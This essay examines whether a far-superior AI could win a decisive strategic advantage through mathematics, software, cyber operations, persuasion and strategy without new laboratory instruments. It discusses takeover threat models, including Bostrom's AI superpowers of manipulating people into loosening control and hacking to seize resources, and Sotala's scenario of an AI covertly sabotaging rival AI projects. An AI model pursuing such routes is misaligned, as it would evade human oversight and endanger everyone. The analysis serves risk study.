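# Could AI gain a decisive advantage without new scientific instruments?

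## The question and the terms it needs

The question is whether someone whose AI was far better than everyone else's could win a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together, solely through work that deals mainly with information and people, such as mathematics, programming, hacking, strategy and propaganda. Much of this work can be done on a computer and needs relatively little equipment. New weapons, medicines and materials, however, mostly come out of laboratories and workshops, where even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a physicist has to wait for engineers to build an accelerator or for cells to grow in a dish. Many people therefore doubt that superhuman AI would quickly bring overwhelming power to whoever had it.

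### Waiting for instruments

The Higgs boson shows how long the wait can be. In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert, and independently Peter Higgs, published a theory of how elementary particles get their mass, which implied a particle that nobody had seen. Theorists had most of what they needed by the early 1970s, as Chalmers recounts in *The thrill of the chase* (2022). In 1976 three of them described how the particle might show up and apologised to experimenters for having no idea how heavy it was. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery on 4 July 2012, 48 years after the prediction. By then CERN had carried out three large collider projects in search of this and related particles. A cleverer theorist in 1976 might have narrowed the search, but could not have produced the collisions needed to find the particle.

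The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) turned this kind of case into a general objection in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

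Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks AI could greatly speed up biology, accepts part of this argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and that superintelligence might not help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Because each experiment often has to build on the last, a large project may also have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Amodei disagrees with Kelly about the longer run. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Better minds might have seen this earlier, and might also invent experiments that replace slow ones. On Amodei's account the doubt is mostly about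 timing, but timing still matters a great deal to whether one party can get far ahead before the others respond.

AI has since become good enough to begin to test this doubt. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés put a problem about antibiotic resistance to Co-Scientist, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools). His team had already solved the problem but had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations, and the top one was the hypothesis that the team had spent most of a decade working to prove. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) uses this story as evidence of how easy it has become to generate ideas. The story also supports Kelly's view, because the reason to believe the agent's hypothesis came from the team's years in the laboratory. The company, which built the agent, draws much the same conclusion,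 writing that in most of science "the lab sets the pace".

The gap is clearer in theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than three dollars per correct answer, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. It at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent, but when the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it pointed out subtle errors in them. Another physicist found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce in ten hours the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

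So testing now holds physicists back more than well-defined calculation, which is no longer much of an obstacle. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on how long physics can hold out against AI, reports that at the end of November 2026 AI had still made no major discovery that physicists generally recognise. Researchers had used GPT-6 Astra to work out a new proposal for quantum gravity, a theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics, but they cannot yet check by experiment or computer whether it is right.

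### Five fields with cheaper trials

A field is *paced by apparatus* when the time it takes to build instruments and run physical experiments limits its progress. Particle physics is a clear example, and so is most of biology. A *trial* is one attempt whose result somebody can observe, which may be a run at a collider or a course of medical treatment followed over years. Five fields have trials of a different sort, and these fields overlap with the "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014).

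In mathematics a trial is an attempted proof together with the check that it holds. The apparatus is a computer at most.

In software, a trial is a run of a program. Software matters more to this question than its share of the economy would suggest, because it includes the algorithms by which AI systems learn.

Cyber operations consist of breaking into, disrupting, or defending computer systems. A trial is an attempted intrusion. Attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software as often as they like, but a failed attempt on the real target may warn the defenders.

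In persuasion, each conversation is a trial, and the result is what the other person believes or does afterwards. One AI system can hold many conversations at once, but each still takes as long as a person needs to read, answer and change their mind.

Strategy means planning against opponents who are also planning. The test of a strategy is a military, political or commercial campaign. A real campaign can last for years and nobody can rerun it, so strategists practise on games and simulations.

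The physical world still limits the pace of at least some of the five fields. Amodei counts communication with people, and even existing software infrastructure, among the things whose speed is limited.

The fields also differ in how an AI system finds out whether it has succeeded. An *automatic check* is a procedure that determines whether an attempt succeeded without human judgment. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and have a computer verify every step. Programmers can run tests on new code. With such a check, an AI system can try and correct its attempts at machine speed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, generates many candidate programs, scores them and derives the next generation from the best, all without human supervision. The same agent can propose a chemical catalyst, but then someone has to make the substance and measure it. Apart from games,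 which have scores, persuasion and strategy have no automatic check of comparable quality, and people go on disputing the consequences of an alliance or an election campaign for decades.

*Fidelity* is how closely a test or simulation matches the situation in which someone will use the result. Kelly writes that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that testing whether the omission matters takes real time. Checking a formal proof by computer loses no fidelity, because mathematicians use the same proof that the computer checks. Testing software on a faithful copy of the system it will run on loses little. A war game loses a lot, and nobody knows in advance which missing details would have decided the war.

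*Compute* is the computing hardware and running time available for training, testing and using AI. Amodei expects the hardware that trains a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Trials on computers are easy to run only for someone with enough compute. Even work done entirely on computers depends on chip manufacturing, whose pace depends on apparatus.

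### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a position from which one actor could achieve military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The advantage required depends on the period. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, and domination may be much harder than destruction because the holder must also withstand later attacks.

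*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI system that killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one, so evidence that AI can do great damage is not yet evidence that it can dominate.

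"World domination" is hard to test for. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more workable definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop every other actor from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop its own, and if it is plausibly willing to do so. Bostrom separates ability from willingness, and his usage fits a question about what AI would make possible. Pimpale's test is still useful for identifying what falls short of a decisive advantage.

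A lead in AI is not enough for a decisive advantage, because the leader may still be unable to stop its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advancing the AI frontier is harder than catching up with it, because followers can learn from the leader's models, and that companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing a model.

Wealth is not enough either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, thought that a firm that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to take over the world's resources. Winning a single contest is also not enough, because after a successful intrusion or a won election the losers can still repair the damage and try again. If they have nuclear weapons, Pimpale points out, the winner must also be able to prevent or survive retaliation.

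The holder might be a state, a company, or an AI system acting on its own. States can make open threats, as nuclear powers do, while a company or a fugitive AI system would usually have to keep its means secret until it used them, since a government that learned of them could step in. Holders also differ in what they are willing to do. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that kills 99 per cent of humanity, which a terrorist group might accept as a means and a democracy would not. Grace also repeats Bostrom's warning to distinguish the people who build an AI system from those who control it. A small company could do all the work of building the system and a government could still end up with the advantage.

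### Ability and power

People easily confuse two questions about the five fields. The first is whether AI can become far better at them than humans. The second is whether being far better would give anyone power over those who are not. Some people doubt the first because they think no amount of intelligence could solve certain problems, such as predicting the distant future of a chaotic system. But even if AI can become far better, the second question remains open.

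GPT-6 Astra outdid the specialists who had written the answers to Raju's theoretical physics problems, but nobody gained power over physicists as a result. One of those specialists, Andreas Karch, told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers through the system each day to look for mistakes, using a free subscription from OpenAI. Grace makes the general point that all the copies of an AI system could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still confer no decisive advantage, because different parties would be using them for different ends. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country need not gain a decisive military advantage from it.

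Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion below Grace's guide, he added that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that the team would not have to outproduce the whole economy if it could overcome the armies, steal faster than the economy grows, or stop its opponents from acting together.

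That reply matters here because theft by computer, deception and splitting alliances can be attempted with very little equipment. Christiano granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world, but wrote that he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked near. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how prepared the defenders are, which we can't determine by measuring the AI alone.

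Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines", which divide along the same line. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control and the AI systems themselves prevail. Adherents of the replacement doctrine may accept that AI will have the ability to do nearly all human work, and expect it to do so, but still deny that it will give one actor the power to prevail over the rest.

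Even the dominance doctrine does not imply that AI could gain a decisive advantage through the five fields alone. Its proponents mention new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences, drone swarms and automated industry, among other means, and most of these need factories, test ranges or laboratories. Advanced cyberwarfare, which they also mention, is the clearest exception. Pimpale observes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. Persuasion might be another exception. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and manipulation, without physical attack, cyberattack or economic superiority.

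## The argument that some fields escape the pace of apparatus

Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of Grace's reading guide, summarises their uses. *Intelligence amplification* lets the system improve its own mind, and *strategizing* lets it achieve distant goals despite opponents. *Social manipulation* lets it win support and get people to loosen their control. *Hacking* lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. *Technology research* produces weapons, surveillance and space transport, and *economic productivity* earns money to spend on the takeover.

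Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that could outwit any single security expert would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams could keep it out by working together.

Of the six abilities, only technology research clearly needs new apparatus. Economic productivity sometimes does, since a carmaker needs a factory to grow but a trading firm doesn't. Planning, talking to people and breaking into computers need only existing machines. Intelligence amplification may not need new machines either, if better algorithms are enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated AI research could speed up AI progress significantly, though it is a separate question how far this could go with a fixed stock of computers.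 A system also wouldn't need all six abilities at the start, because one that was very good at AI research might use that ability to build others it lacked, such as social skills.

These observations suggest an answer to Kelly's charge of "thinkism":

1. What stops a much more intelligent AI from making much faster progress is waiting for instruments and physical experiments.
2. In mathematics, software, cyber operations, persuasion and strategy, little of the work consists of such waiting.
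3. Where there is little to wait for, an AI system can quickly become far better than people.
4. Whoever is far enough ahead in these fields can dominate all rivals without new apparatus.

If all four are true, a decisive strategic advantage need not wait for a laboratory.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that waiting for experiments matters. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a shopping trip that takes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes an hour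 and twelve minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

The same calculation works for any project. Let *s* be the share of the original time that goes on waiting and *k* the factor by which everything else speeds up. Then:

total speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

For the shopping trip, *s* is one third and *k* is 10, which gives 2.5 again. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the reasoning in 1967. The total speedup can never exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. The next table uses illustrative shares to compare a project that spends half its time waiting with one that spends a hundredth of its time waiting.

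| Speedup of everything except waiting (*k*) | Total speedup if *s* = 0.5 | Total speedup if *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 91 |
| No limit | 2 | 100 |

With a thousandfold speedup, ten years' work would still take five years in the first project but about 40 days in the second. Two fields that now advance at the same speed could therefore advance at very different speeds once AI does the thinking, merely because one involves more waiting.

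The steps that do not speed up also take a growing share of the total time. In the shopping trip, choosing the groceries goes from a third of the time to five sixths. *Scaling Science* (2026) predicts a similar shift for research as a whole, with testing as the main bottleneck.

Amdahl's law applies whatever the slow part of research is, which is a problem for the claim that apparatus is what holds a much more intelligent AI back. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. It assumes that about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and that the rest is insight, which has to come one step at a time because each idea builds on the last. The total speedup then cannot exceed ten. At that limit the century would take ten years, the slow end of Amodei's range, while five years would need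 a speedup of 20. If the routine work goes only ten times faster, which the paper calls plausible, the total speedup is 5.3 and the century takes 19 years. On this view, mathematics would also have a slow part, even though mathematicians don't wait for instruments. But these figures assume that insight stays at human speed, which is far from obvious if a machine is having the insights.

The gap between the fields may also be too small to support the argument. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that very advanced AI could speed up the cognitive tasks of biomedical research by at most about 100 times and the physical ones by about 25 times. A project divided equally between them would go 40 times faster. Fields without apparatus would still lead, but biology would be fairly close behind. However, the estimates extrapolate from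 successes in specific and often optimised settings, and if 1 per cent of the same project were waiting time that nobody could shorten, the overall speed-up would fall from 40 times to about 29.

### Replacing tests with thought

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that *s* can shrink, because a good enough thinker needs fewer tests or finds faster ones. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer. AI systems have learned to control robots partly, and sometimes entirely, in simulation. A researcher can also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable one, or combine several experiments and then work out which one caused each effect. A researcher can even skip the test by building a device that works under any of the ten most likely hypotheses.

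The most ambitious of their suggestions is to build something that runs the experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI system might order one bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. Somebody would first have to make and test such a bacterium, which is the usual slow laboratory work. The suggestion is a reason to think biology could speed up after an initial delay, but that delay may be what matters if rivals are close behind.

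Their historical examples give the claim some support. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. People noticed a bottleneck and worked on it, but the project still took thirteen years and sped up partly because it got better apparatus.

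Einstein is a better example of doing without tests. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars around the eclipsed sun and found that their light bent as general relativity predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for this result held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. The observations of Mercury had needed telescopes, but nobody had to build new ones. Decades later, the engineers of the GPS satellites allowed for both possibilities by programming in two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. Einstein's success doesn't show how many more theories a better mind could find in existing data. Particle physicists in the 1970s had a good theory and still didn't know how heavy the Higgs boson was, which suggests that the answer varies a great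 deal from one problem to another.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the mathematician and physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a general reason why thought sometimes can't replace a test. Many systems are what he calls computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict what they will do without going through a certain amount of computation. He adds that such systems always have some aspects that a limited computation can predict, and that science concentrates on those. Irreducibility is much less of a problem in software than in biology, because a programmer who can't predict what a program will do can usually find out by running it. Simulating a living cell also requires an accurate model of it, and getting one may require the very experiments that the simulation was meant to replace.

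People already work differently depending on how easily they can repeat a test. Software engineers try things constantly, and often release a product that doesn't quite work and then fix it. Engineers who build a space probe spend a long time getting it right, because they can't easily send another. They pack it with as many experiments as they can, and with general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth if somebody later thinks of a new experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to show that intelligence adapts when tests are hard to repeat. Fast AI would shorten the preparation, which is mostly thinking, but the probe would still take as long to reach its planet.

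### What a trial costs in the five fields

The claim that the five fields involve little waiting fits some better than others. The entries in this table are rough judgments, with biology added for comparison.

| Field | Cost of a trial | Time per trial | Fidelity | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing time | Seconds to hours to check a formal proof | Complete | Yes, once somebody has stated the theorem formally |
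| Software | Computing time, which is very expensive for training a large AI model | Seconds to hours for most programs, weeks or months for the largest training runs | High on a faithful copy of the system | Yes, for faults that a test can detect |
| Cyber operations | Low on a private copy; on the real target, the risk of discovery | Minutes to days in rehearsal, longer in a real campaign | High if the attacker knows how the target is set up | Yes for getting in, seldom for the political effect |
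| Persuasion | Low per conversation | Minutes, then weeks or more to see whether the effect lasts | High with real people, doubtful with simulated ones | Partly: a purchase or signature is easy to record, a change of mind is not |
| Strategy | Low in a game, enormous in a war | Minutes to days in a game, years in reality | Low in games and simulations | Only in games |
| Biology | Staff, materials and laboratory space | Days to years | High for the thing tested, lower when animals stand in for patients | Seldom |

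Mathematics fits the argument best. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer better and more cheaply than people, and examines what would then limit science. Mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science stand out because all of their research can be done on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up more than others at first, and says that automatic checking in languages such as Lean removes a critical bottleneck.

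Trials that take little time or money speed up research and also supply the practice from which an AI system learns. On the second point, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily one can verify the result. According to Wei, training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the true quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of merely passing or failing. Checking whether a large website works takes a few minutes, even though building it takes a team of engineers years. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

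Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set it, nearly all of which are easy to check. This supports the half of the law about tasks that are easy to check. It is weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to check because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without most of the properties that make checking easy would struggle to become popular, so there are few results on such tasks.

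Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives a shorter list of conditions (quoted in Willison, 2025). An AI system can practise a task if it can start each attempt afresh, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Proving a theorem meets all three conditions. Attacking a private copy of a program does too, but attacking the real target does not always. Persuasion also meets Karpathy's conditions only in part. A system cannot return a person to the state they were in before a conversation, but if it talks to thousands of people, it can try a new approach on the next one.

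### Two meanings of "no experiments"

Neither mathematicians nor statesmen have to wait for new instruments such as particle accelerators, but the reasons differ. Mathematicians don't need experiments because a proof contains everything required to judge it. Statesmen cannot run experiments on grand strategy, which is a state's use of all its means over many years to reach its political ends. For example, nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different American policy and compare the results.

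This difference shows in how well people learn the two kinds of work. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a 1992 table by the psychologist James Shanteau that sorts professions by whether their experts perform well. It lists mathematicians, chess masters, physicists and accountants among those who do, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and several professions that judge people, such as court judges and personnel selectors, among those who don't. Sotala attributes the analysts' trouble to a lack of feedback. Their tasks differ so much that lessons from one may not apply to the next, and they may never find out whether they were right.

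Weather forecasters are also among Shanteau's good performers, although they can't experiment on the atmosphere. They face the same task every day and soon learn whether they got it right. So the problem in grand strategy is a lack of frequent, clear feedback, which experiments are one way of getting. This weakens the claim that an AI system can quickly become far better than people wherever there is little apparatus to wait for, because grand strategy may require no new instrument and still offer no quick way to learn.

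The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing traditions in the study of expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on when people can trust it. The field must have stable connections between what an expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Sotala reports that they saw practically no such stability in long-term political forecasting. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and although it would surely have gone very differently, nobody can work out how. They group warfare with poker, as activities where luck matters a great deal but the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. A commander may therefore be able to learn a good deal about winning battles that does not help a government decide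 which wars to fight.

Organisations do try to learn from events that happen once or never. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how they use rare events to interpret history, and concluded that the methods guarantee neither valid knowledge nor survival. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, replied to ten versions of the more sceptical argument that war is too complex and uncertain for effective strategy to be possible, but still judged the chances of successfully carrying out any particular strategy to be weak at best.

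In the bottleneck formula, *s* is close to zero for writing a plan, which involves no waiting, but close to one for learning whether the plan works, which consists almost entirely of waiting. A strategist that was a thousand times faster could produce a thousand times as many plans in a year, but would still have only one year of new history to learn from. Much of its skill would have to come from elsewhere, such as the historical record or games in which a system can train by self-play, and would have to carry over to real conflicts.

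Poor feedback limits human strategists too, however. They have the same few wars to learn from, and Shanteau's table suggests that experience has not made intelligence analysts very good. A decisive advantage requires being better than one's rivals, who may be far from the best possible play. Sotala makes this point about prediction in general, arguing that limits on what anyone can foresee do not show that humans are already close to them. An AI system might do better by reading more and by making fewer of the mistakes that people make when they are tired or proud. Still, an attacker can rehearse an intrusion until it works, while a government deciding whether to trust an AI adviser with the fate of the country would have little evidence beforehand that its advice was better than the generals'.

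### From skill to power

If an AI system does become far better than people at these kinds of work, it may not need to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous. Sotala argues that a few "crucial capabilities" might be enough. The three he discusses most are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and only the last needs a laboratory. He also points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal. These weapons already exist, so someone who could deceive or impersonate the right people might not need to build any, though this ability would give them a major strategic advantage rather than a decisive one.

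One of Sotala's imagined scenarios ends in domination without new apparatus. A large technology company begins to follow the advice of a strategic AI system. The advice keeps working, and the company grows too powerful for society to stop. The system also writes code that people find hard to understand and that quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The scenario assumes that the company starts with money, customers and data centres, and that the sabotage goes undetected for a long time. It shows that such a route is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

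Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubts the general inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that humans became dominant because their mental abilities were slightly better than other animals'. Davis replied, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no comparable power. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His reply weakens Bostrom's analogy but leaves open what would happen in particular fields, where one can ask more directly what a better hacker or a more persuasive speaker could do.

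None of the five fields fully combines good trials with a direct connection to power. Mathematics has the best trials, but its connection to power is the most indirect, since a theorem harms no rival until someone finds a use for it, such as breaking a code. Grand strategy is directly about power but has the worst trials. Cyber operations come closest to having both, because they can be rehearsed cheaply and affect an opponent immediately. This is why so much of the case for a decisive advantage without new apparatus depends on them.

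Christiano's doubt about the power of wealth applies even where feedback is excellent. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI system that traded shares so well that it gained trillions of dollars, a large part of the world's wealth. Such a system would need no laboratory, and market prices would give it fast and accurate feedback. Another participant replied that the world would close the stock markets permanently before letting a single trader dominate them. The fortune would have value only while other people honoured it.

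## The argument that more intelligence soon stops helping

Some people doubt that AI could become far better than humans at strategy or persuasion, even where it doesn't have to wait for new instruments. They think each gain in intelligence helps less than the one before in such work, so a system could be far more intelligent than any general or diplomat and still do the job only slightly better.

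### What holds intelligence back

Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes applying the same concept to intelligence, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five factors that may limit how much intelligence helps, and all five still matter to some extent when a task requires no new instrument.

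The speed of the outside world matters most where other people have to respond. An AI system can draft a treaty in a minute, but the other government will still take weeks to answer.

Strategists and hackers also need data, because much of what they would like to know is secret. An attacker may not know how a target has set up its network, and a government may not know what its rival intends. Better instruments would not always uncover this information, but theft might, so a system that was very good at hacking could also obtain information useful for strategy.

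Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so sensitive to small disturbances that even a very powerful AI could predict them only marginally further ahead than people with computers can now. His example is the three-body problem, predicting how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Some mathematical problems are hard for a different reason, which is that there are too many possibilities to search. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and unless the cipher has a flaw, a cleverer codebreaker still has to search through them.

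Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei blames these for reducing the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* adds American health care and defence procurement, where people have had creative ideas for decades but lacked the political will to use them. These constraints are much weaker for someone trying to seize power. Amodei counts them partly because an AI system with good values would not want to break laws or harm people. A usurper might not mind doing so, but would have to overcome everyone else's resistance.

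Physical laws are the last constraint, and they limit compute in all five fields. Chips can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre, and every computation needs some energy. But a shortage of chips or electricity will usually limit compute first.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He also applies them to AI that improves AI, which he thinks would keep getting smarter quickly while the other factors limited its effect on the world. But his list comes from an essay about AI's benefits, and he does not treat it as a reason to feel safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explains that the level of AI that worries him is the same one he describes in the essay on benefits.

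### A person with AI against an AI in charge

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman turn the point about complexity into an argument against an AI takeover. They divide work by how soon it can be judged. An engineer can test a bridge design or software before anyone relies on it, but nobody can judge a ten-year plan for a company or a country with confidence until the ten years are up. Barak and Edelman call a system with goals that can be judged soon "short-term AI", even if it drives cars or trades shares, and one that plans over years "long-term AI".

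Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They expect much less of it in long-range strategy, partly because sophisticated prediction methods lose their advantage over longer periods. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until it does no better than the seasonal average. They think the same happens with the decisions of companies and states, which depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict.

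They also think long-range strategy is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of steps, and each step has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through ten steps about 35 per cent of the time, but through a hundred only about three times in 100,000, so it will almost never get a reward to learn from.

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI system that tried to take over would face people who had short-term AI to help them, for example in proving mathematically that important software is secure. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The human can ask an AI adviser to explain a proposal in terms of revenue or market share. The AI chief executive might have a strategy that nobody could explain without going through an enormous tree of moves and countermoves,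 so the board would have to trust it blindly. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

Chess gives a reason to doubt this. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a computer consistently beat computers playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. The two know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and the reason is presumably that the human would no longer add anything. A human chief executive with AI advisers might one day add nothing either, though business, unlike chess, has no fixed rules.

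One commenter on the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so doubts about such strategies in general are not enough. Another objected that scientists also plan far ahead. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not at all obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

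AI systems have also become better at long tasks since 2022. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their example was an operating system that Google said its agents had built. But programmers can test a finished operating system, so this is still the kind of task at which Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well.

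A more serious problem is that Barak and Edelman's argument is about an AI system that acts for itself. A government could leave all the strategy to people and still overwhelm its rivals if its AI for short-term tasks were much better than theirs. Barak and Edelman imagine a future in which all sides have advanced technology and no single system dominates. But if one side's hacking tools were years ahead, the other side could lose even if its human strategists were just as good.

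### Cognitive scores and leadership

Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with figures from a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores come from tests the men took for the army. The first five rows list jobs that Barak and Edelman think require longer-range decisions or decisions about more people.

| Occupation | Mean cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
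|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

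The heads of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

Doctors don't come from the top 0.1 per cent either, but nobody concludes that intelligence is of little use in medicine. On the army's scale of 1 to 9, a profession drawn entirely from the top 0.1 per cent would average close to 9, and none of these professions averages more than 7.4. Chief executives' average score also rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts if bigger firms need longer plans.

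The averages also show who gets a job, not how much intelligence improves the work. Medical schools choose students largely by grades, while voters and company boards look for other things as well. Barak and Edelman reply that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. But they also write that people often disagree about whether a chief executive has done well, and a board that can't tell will struggle to learn whom to hire.

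Even if the table were perfect evidence about people, it would cover a very narrow range of ability. Doctors and the heads of the largest firms are about a third of a standard deviation apart. Nobody in the Swedish sample could read everything a rival had ever published, or make a thousand copies of themselves to look for weak points in a plan. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have learned what a tank could do by comparing strong generals with weak ones. The claim about prediction is a better reason to doubt that more intelligence would keep helping, because if events are chaotic enough, nobody could predict them far ahead, however intelligent they were.

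### How far ahead anyone can see

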